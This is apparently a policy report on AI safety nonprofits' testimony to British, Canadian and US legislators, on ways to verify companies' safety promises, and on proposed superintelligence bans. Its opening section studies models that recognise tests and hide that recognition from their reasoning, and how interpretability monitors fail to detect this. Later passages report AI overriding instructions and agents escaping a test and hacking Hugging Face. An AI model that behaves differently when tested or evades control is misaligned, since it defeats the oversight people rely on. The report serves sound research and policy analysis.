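Interpretability, the study of a model's inner workings, might avoid these problems because it doesn't rely only on how the model behaves, just as a scan can find a disease in a patient who feels fine. But in 2025 the UN Scientific Advisory Board did not consider interpretability reliable enough to convince outsiders, and research from 2026 suggests it still isn't.

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes simple detectors that read the internal activity of six models to tell test prompts from prompts typical of real use. The detectors scored above 0.7, where 0.5 is guessing, so the activity carries some information about whether a prompt looks like a test. However, an inspector would want to know whether the model recognised a particular test on a particular occasion, and researchers usually cannot check a detector's answer to that.

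Donnelly and colleagues trained a version of Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B to put a section sign (§) in its reply whenever it recognised a test, without mentioning the test in its reasoning. The sign let them check whether interpretability methods could detect that recognition. They tried three kinds of method on the model's internal activity from before the sign appeared: simple detectors, translation of the activity into words, and a second model trained to answer questions about the activity. None could reliably predict the sign. The researchers considered this an easy case because the model relied on conspicuous clues.

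That is one fairly small model, and better methods may come. But even if a method satisfied a company's own researchers, an outsider would still need the model's weights and some assurance that the company had not picked the one method that made its model look good.

### Who has to let the inspector in?

Promises about conduct are easier to check because conduct leaves traces such as emails, test logs and employees' memories. There is reason to check them, since Baker and his co-authors cite reports that leading AI companies had fallen short of commitments to invest in safety, rushed products out and suppressed whistleblowers. The four main ways of checking require different things from the company.

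| Method | What it can establish | What it needs from the company | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Independent audit | Whether the company followed its own procedures, and what its records show | Documents, staff time and often the model itself | The company may choose what to show, and often pays the auditor |
| Government testing institute | What a model did in the government's own tests | Access before release, and help with running the model | Without legal powers, it depends on goodwill |
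| Incident reporting | What went wrong in real use | Monitoring that notices failures, and honesty about them | Silence may mean safety or poor monitoring |
| Whistleblower protection | What managers knew, and whether they ignored it | No cooperation, only that it does not retaliate | Somebody has to know and be willing to speak |

Audits are well suited to checking specific promises. If a company has said that it tests every model for dangerous biological knowledge before release, an auditor can ask for the dated results, check that they belong to the released version, and find out who approved the release. An audit might also expose a case like the one Iulian Serban of LawZero described to British parliamentarians, in which a manager told an engineer to ignore failed tests, but only if somebody had written the order down or was willing to talk about it.

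Unlike a commercial auditor, a government institute does not need the company's fees, and it can use secret knowledge of weapons that no government would give to a private firm. It can also compare companies if they all cooperate.

Incident reports are valuable because they come from real use, where the test problem largely disappears. Some are voluntary, such as the misalignment reports in which OpenAI describes unexpected behaviour by its own models, though the company acknowledges that its monitors may miss misbehaviour. Legislators can also make reporting compulsory. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, gave developers of the largest models 15 days to tell the state about a critical safety incident. But judging companies by the number of incidents they report could penalise those with excellent monitoring, because they will find more failures than companies that hardly look.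 A regulator would have to inspect the monitoring as well as the reports.

Whistleblowers can reveal what the other methods are most likely to miss, such as a second set of results or a spoken instruction. Baker suggests keeping their reports confidential and narrow in scope, which should make it harder for a company or government to dismiss them as leaks of trade secrets. An engineer can testify that the company skipped a test, but she probably can't say whether the model would have passed it.

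The four methods work better together. A whistleblower can tell an auditor which files to ask for, and an incident can reveal gaps in a testing institute's tests. None of them resolves developers' reasonable worry about handing their models to outsiders.

### A secret test on a secret model

Confidential computing, a security feature of recent chips, could ease that worry. It lets two parties run a program on their combined secrets without either seeing the other's. Suppose an evaluator has 200 secret questions about dangerous biology, and a developer has an unreleased model. The developer is afraid that the evaluator will copy the model. The evaluator is afraid that the developer will train the model on the questions. They could proceed as follows:

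1. They agree on a short program that puts the questions to the model, marks the answers and reports only the total. Both sides read the code.
2. The chip loads the program into a protected area and issues a signed statement of exactly what it has loaded. Both sides check that this is the program they approved.
3. Each side encrypts its secret so that only the protected area can unlock it.
4. The program runs, reports "62 out of 200" and deletes everything else.

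The evaluator never gets the model, the developer never sees the questions, and the company that owns the computer can't read either. The UN Scientific Advisory Board wrote that some forms of verification could already use this feature. The parties have to keep the output small, because the results would gradually reveal the questions if the program gave a mark for each one or the developer could run slightly different models without limit.

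The protection works against a prying business partner or an ordinary hacker, but the Board doubted that it would hold against everything a state can do. A government with the chip in its own laboratory can attack the hardware directly. Everyone also has to trust the manufacturer, whose signature makes the chip's statement believable. A British regulator might accept an American company's signature, but China would have good reason not to.

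Even with perfect hardware, the score of 62 would be genuine only for the model the developer supplied, which might not be the one it sells. The program could also report a digital fingerprint of the model, a short code that changes if anything in the model changes, but somebody would then have to compare it with the fingerprints of the models on the company's servers. Encryption also does not stop a model from recognising the 200 questions as a test.

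### Are these checks good enough for domestic law?

There is a good case that imperfect checks are enough to hold companies to their promises, because a regulator doesn't need certainty to change what companies do. Suppose that skipping a safety test saves a company $2 million and the fine for getting caught is $50 million. Skipping the test loses money on average once the chance of getting caught exceeds 4%. An occasional audit and a few employees who might talk could easily raise the chance above that. A rival government is harder to deter, because no one can fine it $50 million and it may think it has far more to gain by cheating.

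Other industries also rely on imperfect checks. Food inspectors, for example, don't see what a restaurant does between visits. If a chatbot turns out to give harmful advice, its maker can change it and the regulator can tighten the rule. For the harms that concerned many of the British witnesses, such as discrimination in hiring, checking and correcting in this way could do a lot of good even if it misses many violations.

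The case against a weak check is that it may be worse than none if people relax because of it. In an invented example, 10 of 100 models are dangerous, and every safe model passes the test. If the dangerous models don't recognise the test and two of them pass, 2 of the 92 certified models are dangerous, or about 2%. If they do recognise it and eight pass, the figure is 8 of 98, or about 8%, which is little better than the 10% before testing. A minister looking at the certificates could not tell the two situations apart. In either case, a company could show its certificate to customers, and perhaps to a judge.

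Baker points out that even after a government verifies that a model scored below some limit on a risk test, it still has to work out whether that makes the model safe enough. OpenAI warns that evidence that justified confidence in one generation of models may not be enough for the next, so certificates would have to expire quickly.

The argument for imperfect checks is stronger when mistakes can be corrected. Bourgon fears that the first serious failure will be a catastrophe, in which case fines and corrections would be little use. For failures like that, passing today's tests is weak evidence of safety, and a legislature that relied on it would be taking a risk, perhaps without knowing it. It could reduce the danger of false assurance by limiting what a certificate may claim. An auditor can establish that "this company ran these tests on this version, with these results". Li and colleagues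 would add a measure of how easily models can recognise the tests, which would at least help readers judge how far to trust the score.

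## How do committees and officials weigh what these witnesses say?

British committees have accepted that AI companies' models should be tested more readily than that AI could end humanity. In 2024 a House of Lords committee called for compulsory tests even though it thought the warnings of extinction were exaggerated. In September 2026 the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights also recommended compulsory tests, along with a ban on developing AI that might escape human control. Both committees' main recommendations concern companies that a British regulator could reach, and leave open how Britain would check on a foreign laboratory. In Canada, the Commons ethics committee had heard most of the nonprofit witnesses, but there was no sign of a report from it by early December 2026.

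### Tests without the apocalypse

In 2023, the Lords Communications and Digital Committee held hearings on large language models, the technology behind chatbots. According to SCL, a British society for technology lawyers, the committee's report said that apocalyptic fears must not distract policymakers from more immediate dangers such as cyber-attacks, terrorist content and disinformation. The committee also thought the government had become so focused on a narrow idea of AI safety that the UK might miss the economic benefits of AI.

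The committee did not rule out a catastrophe, though. It considered one less likely than the everyday harms, but noted that dangerous capabilities might spread quickly and uncontrollably, and that there were no early warning indicators. That last point weakens its judgement of likelihood, because if nobody would see a catastrophe coming, the lack of warning signs so far is little reassurance. The assessment is also nearly three years old and concerned much weaker models than today's.

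In its report, the committee called for mandatory safety tests for high-risk models, a way for copyright holders to check training data for breaches, and a rule that companies must declare what their web crawlers are for. Although it dismissed the fear of extinction, the committee still wanted outsiders to be able to check several of AI companies' claims. The case for these checks doesn't depend on believing in superintelligence, so nonprofits can make it to listeners who doubt that superintelligence is coming.

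Some of the committee's caution about tests can be traced to a November 2023 hearing, where Lord Hall asked whether tests before release should be mandatory and what the drawbacks would be. According to the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's *Large language models* (2023), Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face, a company that hosts openly released models, said that assessments before release were necessary but that some effects, such as those on jobs, would appear only once models were in use. Moez Draief of Mozilla.ai said that the industry had no standard way to evaluate models, and that only a few could afford to pass very onerous tests. The report asked for tests but also warned of a "real and growing" risk of regulatory capture, in which large companies shape the rules to suit themselves.

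### A ban among twenty recommendations

The Joint Committee on Human Rights published its report on 14 September 2026. According to Mondaq's *Joint Committee On Human Rights Publishes Report On The Regulation Of AI*, the committee concluded that existing law was not fit for purpose because it applies mostly to the businesses that use AI systems and hardly at all to the developers who build them. Several of the committee's recommendations closely resemble what witnesses had asked for.

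| Witness | What the witness told the committee | What the committee recommended |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Michael Birtwistle, Ada Lovelace Institute | Start with developers, set requirements before sale, and let the government remove unsafe products | Duties at every stage from design to use, prior approval for high-risk systems, and a power to order withdrawal |
| Iulian Serban, LawZero | Independent audits with full access to models and training data | Compulsory testing of powerful new models by the AI Security Institute, and information about where data came from |
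| Roman Yampolskiy, University of Louisville | Ban uncontrolled superintelligence in the UK and seek a worldwide ban | A ban on developing very powerful AI that may evade human control |
| Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator | The problems AI poses for privacy are not "insurmountable under the current legislation" | A new AI law and a single oversight body |

Resemblance alone does not prove that a witness influenced the committee. The EU's AI Act already prohibits some uses of AI and puts duties on developers, and Mondaq's *What Should AI Regulation Look Like* notes that the committee's list of prohibited practices follows the European example. The last row is stronger evidence of influence, because the committee heard a regulator defend the existing law and decided otherwise.

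The proposed ban got little publicity. The committee's press release, reproduced in Wired-Gov's *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks*, gives subliminal techniques and the misuse of biometric data as examples of what to prohibit, but doesn't mention superintelligence. A campaigner can fairly say that a parliamentary committee has recommended a ban, but it was one item in a long list, and the committee wanted a public consultation to settle the details.

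Those details would be difficult. In Ottawa, the House of Commons Standing Committee on Access to Information, Privacy and Ethics reported that witnesses from the AI company Conjecture defined superintelligence as AI that is more competent than all humans at every relevant mental task and can act beyond human oversight and control. The British recommendation emphasises control, so an inspector would not have to measure intelligence but would have to establish whether a model *could* evade control. That would be hard to test because a model that recognises a test may behave well in it. The ban would also apply to the development of new models, whereas the AI Security Institute would examine the models themselves, so somebody would already have built a forbidden model by the time the institute could test it.

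Yampolskiy's evidence may not be the main reason for the recommendation. Lord Alton was chair when Yampolskiy testified, but by September the chair was Alex Sobel, who introduced his own bill to ban superintelligence that month. The testimony may have persuaded Sobel, or he may have been convinced already. Later events may also have influenced the recommendation. The report cited a security incident at OpenAI in July 2026, five months after the last hearing, as an example of AI overriding its instructions.

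Officials were less impressed. MyJoyOnline's *UK lawmakers demand new law to address AI threat to human rights* quotes a government spokesperson who replied that the UK has the best-resourced security institute in the world. That may well be true, but the committee had complained that the institute lacks legal powers, which a bigger budget doesn't provide. The government's deadline to respond then passed with no commitments, according to Privacy International.

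Lawyers who advise businesses had more specific objections. Ludlam, Beard and O'Connor (2026), in *AI & Human Rights*, doubted that one body could know enough about fields as different as healthcare and legal services. They also pointed out that companies keep updating AI after release, so there is never a final version. This makes prior approval difficult. If a regulator approves a model in June and the company changes it in July, somebody has to decide whether the approval still holds. Requiring a new approval for every small change would be unworkable, but letting the company decide which changes matter would give back much of the discretion the committee wanted to take away.

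### Finished and unfinished reports in Ottawa

ControlAI testified before the Canadian Senate's human rights committee, whose chair, Senator Paulette Senior, has personally signed ControlAI's campaign statement. Yet the executive summary of the committee's report, *Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, opens with jobs, schools and public services rather than superintelligence. The committee found AI's net effect on the number of jobs inconclusive, but thought it might reduce entry-level work for young people and deepen existing inequalities. Its other concerns included surveillance at work and discrimination by algorithms.

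Senior's committee had set out to study human rights and economic security, so this emphasis is hardly a snub to ControlAI. A chair who agrees with a campaign also has to find wording that the other members will accept. The summary does criticise the lack of meaningful ways to hold anyone accountable for AI's harms, which is partly a verification problem. But a worker who believes an algorithm got her dismissed needs to see her employer's records, which a treaty inspector counting chips would not provide.

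Another Senate committee has approached AI through public trust. In its interim report, the Standing Senate Committee on Social Affairs, Science and Technology (2026) treated low trust as an expression of concern and described sharing knowledge as a way to build trust. Sharing knowledge is worthwhile, but a good explanation can lead people to trust a system even if nobody has checked that the explanation is true. According to the Senate of Canada, the committee had held six meetings on AI in 2026 by the time of the interim report, and its final report is due by 31 December.

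The House of Commons ethics committee's study was delayed, but the industry committee got further. It last met on AI on 16 June 2026, and Nello Giuliani, a student volunteer at the disarmament group Mines Action Canada, wrote that a report was expected once the House returned in the fall. Giuliani thought the study had covered AI safety only superficially, and noted that autonomous weapons came up just once, when Yoshua Bengio testified. Mines Action Canada campaigns against such weapons, so that observation reflects the group's own concern. The committee had also heard Samuel Buteau of ControlAI describe how countries might inspect each other's supercomputers. But it was studying AI in Canada's strategic industries, so its report is unlikely to devote much space to inspections abroad.

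Committee remits may be the nonprofits' biggest obstacle in Canada. Whether one country can verify another's promises is a matter for foreign policy and defence, but the nonprofits have mostly raised it with committees on ethics, industry, transport and human rights, which can each reasonably regard it as another committee's job. Legree described members as engulfed by studies of AI's effects on particular industries and groups of people, which helps to explain their interest in a single committee on AI. Verification would fall within that committee's remit, though it would have many other subjects to study.

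### What members ask about

Members repeatedly ask what the terms mean, how soon the danger might arrive, whether rules would hurt their own economy, whether their country can do anything alone, and whether the witness is exaggerating.

Requests for definitions have been among the most productive questions. When Canadian members asked what a law should forbid or what anyone should measure, witnesses had to stop talking about superintelligence in general and name things an inspector might find, such as large data centres or AI that does AI research. Witnesses from outside the nonprofits also find definitions difficult. In 2023 Baroness Fraser asked Draief how open a model had to be before he would call it open source, and pressed him on whether the code and the training data had to be freely available. He replied that openness was a scale with many dimensions and that he could not give her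 a number. Legislators need a cut-off because somebody will have to obey it, but experts who work with the technology tend to see a continuum.

Committees and officials have to judge for themselves how quickly to regulate AI. Michael Geist, a law professor, told the industry committee that the pressure to regulate quickly was "understandable but risky", and gave Canada's failed privacy and AI bill as an example of a rushed response. Lord Fairfax took the opposite view in the Lords debate that ControlAI had helped him prepare for. According to Westminster Brief, he feared that the UK might have only about five years to protect itself from superintelligence. The next speaker said that businesses were profiting from AI and that the whole country was benefiting, which could be true even if Lord Fairfax is right about the danger.

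Members of all three legislatures worry about the economic cost of acting. In Washington, Dusty Johnson asked how to trade off safety against speed. In Ottawa, Senator Duncan Wilson expected companies to leave for countries with looser rules. This concern does appear in the reports. The British human rights committee wanted lighter duties for less risky systems and no unjustified burdens on businesses, especially small ones. A nonprofit that explains who would be exempt from its proposal is addressing a question the committee will have to cover in its report.

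Canadian and British members also ask what their country could achieve if the United States, China or Russia refused to take part. This is close to a question about verification, but witnesses have mostly answered by discussing incentives to join. Luc Thériault was unusual in asking repeatedly how verification would work.

Some members plainly think the witnesses are alarmists. One told an Oxford researcher in 2023 that his scenario was unrealistic, and Senator Paula Simons compared Connor Leahy's campaign to the war on machines in *Dune*. Others have encouraged the alarm. Before Yampolskiy spoke to the Joint Committee on Human Rights, Lord Alton read out Stephen Hawking's prediction that AI would redesign itself and supersede humans, and said the members wondered what this would mean for the human race. At the next month's hearing, he described the inquiry as being about the regulation of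 AI "if it is possible".

Sir Desmond Swayne asked two professors to rate their concern from one to ten. The question was cruder than most, but it got comparable answers from people who disagreed. The committee could not learn from the ratings why one said eleven and the other four or five. A member who decides that a witness is an alarmist may also stop examining the witness's proposal. Simons put her questions to the other witness, so she never tested Leahy's "trust-but-verify regime".

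### Money and motive

The Lords committee discussed motives unusually openly. Baroness Harding, who said she was being deliberately provocative, asked how far the arguments for closed models, which a company keeps to itself, and for open ones were just commercial self-interest. Solaiman, who worked for a company with an interest in openness, replied that regulators should always be somewhat sceptical of people from industry. Adriano Koshiyama of the AI auditing company Holistic AI recalled a large corporate client that had looked for a case for closed software. The argument was that a company in control of its product could pay an outsider to test it and accept liability if it went wrong. This is a decent argument, even though the client wanted it for selfish reasons.

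John McDermid, a professor of safety-critical systems at the University of York, gave the most useful reply. He said that openness does not help if what you are shown is too complex to understand, and that he did not want to look at two billion of a model's internal numbers. He would rather work out what information people need to judge the risk, and ask for that. Committee members can then inspect specific information instead of arguing about whom to trust, whoever is paying the witness.

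AI safety nonprofits don't sell chatbots, but they do have donors, and critics argue that a few wealthy funders can make one view of AI look like the opinion of many independent experts. Critics also say that talk of extinction draws attention away from people whom AI is harming today, and may lead to rules that only the largest companies can afford to follow. The first criticism has some merit. The Future of Life Institute was one of LawZero's first donors, and people from both organisations have testified. Leahy advised ControlAI while he was running Conjecture, and later joined ControlAI's staff. Even if donors don't tell anyone what to say, their choice of which groups to support influences which experts have the time to write briefs and travel to hearings.

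The groups can answer that they would make no money from halting superintelligence, while the companies building AI stand to make a great deal by continuing. They also encourage legislators not to take their word for it. Leticia García Martínez of ControlAI begins her briefings with the 2023 extinction statement, which heads of AI companies signed, and Malo Bourgon of MIRI asked Canadian members to question the heads of such companies under oath. Pointing to the companies' own leaders is a good answer to the charge that donors invented the fear. It gives less support to the groups' proposals, because a chief executive can agree that extinction is a risk without agreeing to a ban or saying that anyone could verify one.

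How much the funding should matter depends on the kind of claim. If a witness says that a power meter can detect AI training, another laboratory can repeat the experiment, and the donor soon becomes irrelevant. Nobody can check by experiment a forecast that superintelligence will arrive within five years, so a member has to rely much more on the witness's judgement and has more reason to ask what might have influenced it. Anthony Aguirre's claim that a verification scheme is "absolutely feasible" falls somewhere in between. Engineers can test parts of the scheme now, but whether rival governments would accept the result is a matter of opinion.

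### Do witness lists decide the conclusions?

Geist's analysis of the Commons heritage committee is the most detailed argument that they do. He points out that rights holders' groups made up a large share of the 43 witnesses, and that the committee organised its conclusions around "authorization, remuneration and transparency", the framework those groups were promoting. According to him, the report cited the few witnesses who disagreed, but their views had no effect on the recommendations. He also quotes the report's admission that the testimony "did not yield a consensus" on how to balance innovation and the protection of creators.

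The borrowed framework is better evidence than the number of witnesses, because a reader can trace it from a particular group into the report. Members who already favoured the rights holders might have recommended that developers get permission before training on copyrighted work even if they had heard 20 witnesses instead of 43. The committee might also have been right. Hugh Stephens (2026), in *Like Wasps at a Picnic*, treats Geist's criticism as a distraction from the report. According to Karadeglija (2026), in *AI content should be labelled, heritage committee says*, the committee reported that most of the testimony expressed "profound concerns" about the future of creative work. It makes sense to ask people whose livelihoods are at risk, although the rules would affect other people too.

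The inquiry into AI by Britain's Joint Committee on Human Rights is a partial test of Geist's claim. The committee's inquiry page lists ten witnesses at its 2026 hearings: four from AI or technology companies (Google, Meta, Microsoft and Locai Labs), three from regulators, one from a consultancy, the AI minister, and Serban, the only one from an AI safety nonprofit. The committee asked for a powerful new regulator and a ban, although this witness list should have led to a gentle report if members simply followed the majority.

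The test is only partial because the committee had heard a different mix of witnesses in 2025, including Privacy International and the Ada Lovelace Institute. Silkie Carlo of the civil liberties group Big Brother Watch had criticised the government's outlook as too optimistic and commercial, according to Computer Weekly. The companies did not all oppose regulation either, and executives told the committee they would welcome more consistent standards around the world, Computer Weekly reported. But on the ban, at least, the number of witnesses on each side can't have been decisive, since Yampolskiy was in the minority in requesting it.

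A nonprofit's place on a witness list probably matters less than whether the committee is studying the nonprofit's subject. Wyatt Tessari L'Allié of AI Governance and Safety Canada appeared before both the ethics and heritage committees, but the heritage committee's report was not about AI safety. Its 13 recommendations include consent for training, labels on AI-generated content and disclosure of training data, much as one would expect from a committee responsible for culture.

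Rights holders have nevertheless persuaded committees to recommend checks. The heritage committee wanted developers to disclose the sources of their training data, and the Lords committee had gone further by asking for a way for rights holders to check the data themselves. Rights holders are an identifiable group and know what they want to look for. The AI safety groups are asking for checks on everyone's behalf, to guard against a harm that has not yet happened, so it is harder for a committee to say who should check and what they should expect to find.

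### When the warning comes from inside the companies

In September 2026 the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee invited Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to an urgent hearing on 13 October. According to LBC's *Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to face MPs amid AI safety concerns*, the committee's chair, Liam Byrne, wrote that recent warnings from "industry leaders and whistleblowers" had shown that British policy and international agreements were "not yet fit for the future". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had just called for slower AI development, with support from Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman. Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic engineer, had resigned, saying that the people building superintelligence believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

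ControlAI had been telling British lawmakers much the same thing since late 2024. A simple calculation suggests why members might react more strongly when they hear it from a company. Suppose a member thinks there is a 10% chance that the danger is serious. A campaign group founded to warn about AI would very probably issue a warning either way, say with a 95% chance if the danger is serious and 90% if it isn't. Its warning should therefore raise the member's estimate only to about 10.5%. An executive who risks losing business by speaking up might have a 30% chance of doing so if the danger is serious and 5% if it isn't, and that warning should raise the estimate to 40%.

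The numbers are invented, and the second result depends on the executive having something to lose. If he expects new rules to hurt his smaller rivals more than his own company, he might issue the warning with a probability of 20% even when the danger isn't serious. The estimate then rises only to 14%. The Lords worried about this kind of regulatory capture in 2024. It is also a reason to value Coxon's warning differently from Amodei's, since an engineer who resigns gives up a salary and gains no market share. The calculation also leaves out any evidence that comes with a warning. A campaigner who brings an experiment or a document gives the member something to judge on its own merits.

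The business committee planned to ask about measures close to those nonprofits had been requesting. Its members wanted to discuss whether companies should have to submit models to independent safety tests before release, instead of deciding for themselves which ones need scrutiny. They also planned to ask whether the companies would accept mandatory reporting of serious incidents, including AI deception and loss of human control, and what international requirements could prevent a "race to the bottom".

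The companies know the most about whether such checks would work, but they also have an interest in the answer. Byrne's committee asked them to answer its questions in writing before the hearing. Written answers can include technical detail that rarely fits into a hearing, and members can show them to an independent expert before they question the executives.

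## Has the testimony changed what governments do?

Nonprofits have influenced what many legislators say and sign, and a British MP has introduced a bill that ControlAI wrote. But by early December 2026, none of Canada, the UK and the US had adopted a ban on superintelligence or a method of checking that other countries were complying with one. The British and Canadian prime ministers called for international action on AI that autumn, but they did so after a security incident at OpenAI and warnings from inside AI companies, so it is hard to tell how much the nonprofits contributed.

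### What lawmakers have signed

By December 2025 more than 100 UK parliamentarians had backed ControlAI's call for binding rules on the most powerful AI. According to City AM's *MPs push for stricter AI rules as UK lags*, they included Lord Browne, a former defence secretary, and wanted Keir Starmer, then prime minister, to resist American pressure against regulation. The government made no new commitment, replying that AI was already regulated and that its framework could keep pace. In a written answer that month, recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), AI minister Kanishka Narayan said that the possibility of superintelligence "must be taken seriously" and pointed to the AI Security Institute's work on the evidence.

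Speaking in a debate takes a legislator more effort than signing a statement. The House of Lords held two debates on superintelligence in January 2026. Parallel Parliament's *Superintelligent AI* (2026) records that in the second, Baroness Foster of Aghadrumsee thanked ControlAI for its support, as Lord Fairfax had in the first. In February another peer, Hunt, named ControlAI twice in *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research* and argued that the UK should lead talks on a moratorium. These acknowledgements are better evidence of influence than a list of names, because the speakers said where they had got help.

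ControlAI's Canadian *Campaign Statement* of June 2026 is more specific. It calls on Canada to negotiate an international "trust but verify" regime to prohibit superintelligent AI. Its page lists about a dozen MPs and senators, including Liberals and Conservatives, and Martin Champoux signed on behalf of the Bloc Québécois MPs. Everyone who signed has endorsed verification in principle. However, the statement does not mention chips, inspectors or data centres, so supporters have not had to decide whether Canada should let foreign inspectors into its data centres.

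### Two bills and two definitions

Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill on 8 September 2026. ControlAI had drafted it with support from a parliamentary lawyer, Daniel Greenberg, according to ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill*. The bill's definition of superintelligence covers any AI system that could seriously damage the UK's security because it can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the relevant human authorities (Mondaq, 2026). In the published draft, these are the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services and the police.

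ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* relies mostly on precursors to superintelligence, as Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour had recommended in Ottawa, because nobody could safely test whether a model can defeat the army. These precursors include computing power, AI that carries out AI research with little human direction, and four skills: hacking, manipulating people, acquiring money and developing dangerous technology. Under the bill, anyone who intentionally pursued automated AI research could go to prison for life, and a company could be fined £18 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever was greater.

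Under the draft, monitoring would begin with the companies that supply computing power. Ministers would designate the most important suppliers, and each would keep a register of its customers, how much computing they received and, as far as the supplier knew, what they wanted it for. The suppliers would regularly report their total capacity and their largest customers' shares of it, and would have to report any suspected offence. Inspectors could enter business premises, copy records and require a company to let them test its AI system. They could forbid the company to watch the test or keep the questions, which would make it harder to train the next model to pass.

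Andrea Miotti had told Canadian members that operators should disclose what their customers were doing, and the draft turns that idea into a procedure. The procedure still depends on customers telling their suppliers the truth. Like the UN board's reporting proposal, it also works poorly for companies that own their data centres.

To cover other countries, the draft would require the government to seek a treaty with verification, inspection and enforcement good enough to give "a reasonable degree of assurance". It leaves the methods to negotiators, and its standard is probably lower than MIRI would accept.

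The ban could reach well beyond superintelligence. Under the draft, work designed to materially improve any of the four skills counts as helping to develop superintelligence. Programming and hacking overlap, so a company that wanted to sell a better coding assistant would have to worry about also making it better at hacking. The draft would require precautions against skills that carry over, but an expert would still have to judge whether an improvement was "material". A cautious company might move its research out of the UK instead.

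The bill is unlikely to become law. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI* notes that private members' bills very rarely pass, because Parliament gives them little time and they usually lack government support. Figueiredo reported that ministers would not back this one but were "exploring" narrower measures against risks to national security. The government also rejected amendments to a cyber-security bill that would have let ministers shut down data centres in an emergency. According to Mondaq, the Cabinet Office said the UK could not "simply turn AI off", because people could still develop or misuse systems elsewhere. This is a fair objection to a switch that covers only the UK, and ControlAI gives the same reason for wanting a treaty.

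In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September. Their summary of the bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, gives two definitions of artificial superintelligence, and a system needs to meet only one. The first covers AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The second covers AI that can plan and carry out the "disempowerment of humanity", including by overthrowing the US government.

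The American and British definitions could classify the same model differently. A system that surpassed people at mathematics, law and medicine but could not act on its own might meet the first American definition but not the British one. A specialised hacking system that could paralyse the police might meet only the British one. The first American definition is also broad enough that a court might apply it to models already on sale. To verify a joint ban, the two countries would have to agree on what their inspectors were looking for.

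Sanders and Casar propose a cabinet-level agency to monitor frontier AI from development to use and supervise the removal of dangerous abilities. Development of advanced AI would stop until the agency was running and had set rules. The United States would also pursue international agreements and use export controls. The summary does not explain how the agency would find an undeclared project, or how compliance with the agreements and export controls would be checked.

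When Sanders announced the bill, Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reported that its full text was not yet public and its support unclear. Pinsent Masons thought it unlikely to advance against a Republican majority and an administration that favours AI development. In *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, Miotti says ControlAI had shared a draft of its own with congressional offices in both parties. But Miotti says that draft would let other AI development continue, whereas Sanders and Casar want a general pause on advanced AI.

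### Carney, Burnham and Trump

Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, proposed an international "technology stability board" in mid-September 2026. CityNews' *As the debate over AI’s safety rages on around the world* (2026) reports that he wanted it modelled on the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates the work of national financial authorities. That board has no legal power over its members, but it reviews whether they have implemented agreed standards. A similar body for AI could check whether each country had set up competent auditors. Carney did not propose that it search for secret data centres, which would be a very different job.

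His AI minister, Evan Solomon, avoided a direct answer that week when asked whether AI posed an existential risk, but announced that Canada and Germany would invest up to $300 million in safe AI development by Yoshua Bengio and LawZero. This is the most tangible thing a government has done for any of the nonprofits whose staff testified. The investment pays for research into a safer design, but it does not require any company to undergo the independent audits that LawZero's Iulian Serban had requested in London. Bengio's scientific reputation would probably have attracted government money without any testimony.

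In the UK, Andy Burnham, prime minister since July, went further on 30 November. He told the Commons Liaison Committee, made up of committee chairs, that he wanted the G20 to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI in November 2027. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* lists the compact's four aims: people can control AI and step in when it goes wrong, developers are open about risks and incidents, independent experts can check how developers manage those risks, and AI serves the public good.

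The third aim is a form of verification, similar to what Serban and Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute had asked British parliamentarians for. But it applies to companies, so it would not tell Britain whether a rival government was hiding a project. Burnham did not say who the experts would be or whether they could demand access. For now he has only asked companies to be transparent and offered them help from the AI Security Institute, which still lacks legal powers. The institute was due to publish proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting in Miami, which may supply some of the missing detail.

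Donald Trump took the opposite position on 14 September. He posted that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART" president, and described opposition to AI and data centres as a conspiracy that pleased only China, according to Associated Press' *Trump dismisses new AI guardrails* (2026). His administration has been less consistent. In June it had issued an executive order and a memorandum on AI security, which Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, saw as a more cautious approach. In November, after meeting Xi Jinping, Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed, as Catherine Thorbecke (2026) reported in *The AI arms race has a new front*. He gave no details. This is closer to the narrow dialogue with Beijing that Mark Beall had suggested to Congress 17 months earlier, but the resemblance does not show that Beall's testimony influenced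 Trump.

| Commitment or position | Means of verification |
| --- | --- |
| UK parliamentarians' statement | None |
| Canadian "trust but verify" statement | Verification in principle, with no method |
| Sobel's bill | Registers of computing, inspections and tests within the UK; a duty to seek a treaty that includes verification |
| Sanders and Casar's bill | A federal agency to monitor AI systems; no method for checking other countries |
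| Carney's technology stability board | None stated |
| Burnham's Manchester Compact | Independent experts to check developers; no stated way to check governments |
| Trump's "joint guardrails" | None stated |

Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, did mention verification. CityNews reports that she said in September that Europe wanted to work with Canada, the UK and others on "model evaluation, verification, early warning" and AI security. These partners already largely trust one another, which would make cooperation easier to start. Their work might also produce methods that rivals could use later.

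### What came first?

If testimony changed a government's position, the change should come after the testimony, and no event in between should explain it better. The events of 2026 make the second condition hard to meet.

| Date | Testimony and campaigning | Other events | Government positions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| November–December 2025 | Malo Bourgon and Leahy testify in Ottawa, and Roman Yampolskiy in London; over 100 UK parliamentarians back ControlAI | | UK says existing regulation can keep pace |
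| January–February 2026 | Miotti and Anthony Aguirre testify in Ottawa; the Lords hold two debates | | |
| April–June 2026 | Leahy and Samuel Buteau call for "trust but verify"; ControlAI publishes its UK draft and the Canadian statement | | Trump administration issues two directives on AI security |
| July 2026 | | OpenAI agents escape a test and hack Hugging Face | Burnham takes office |
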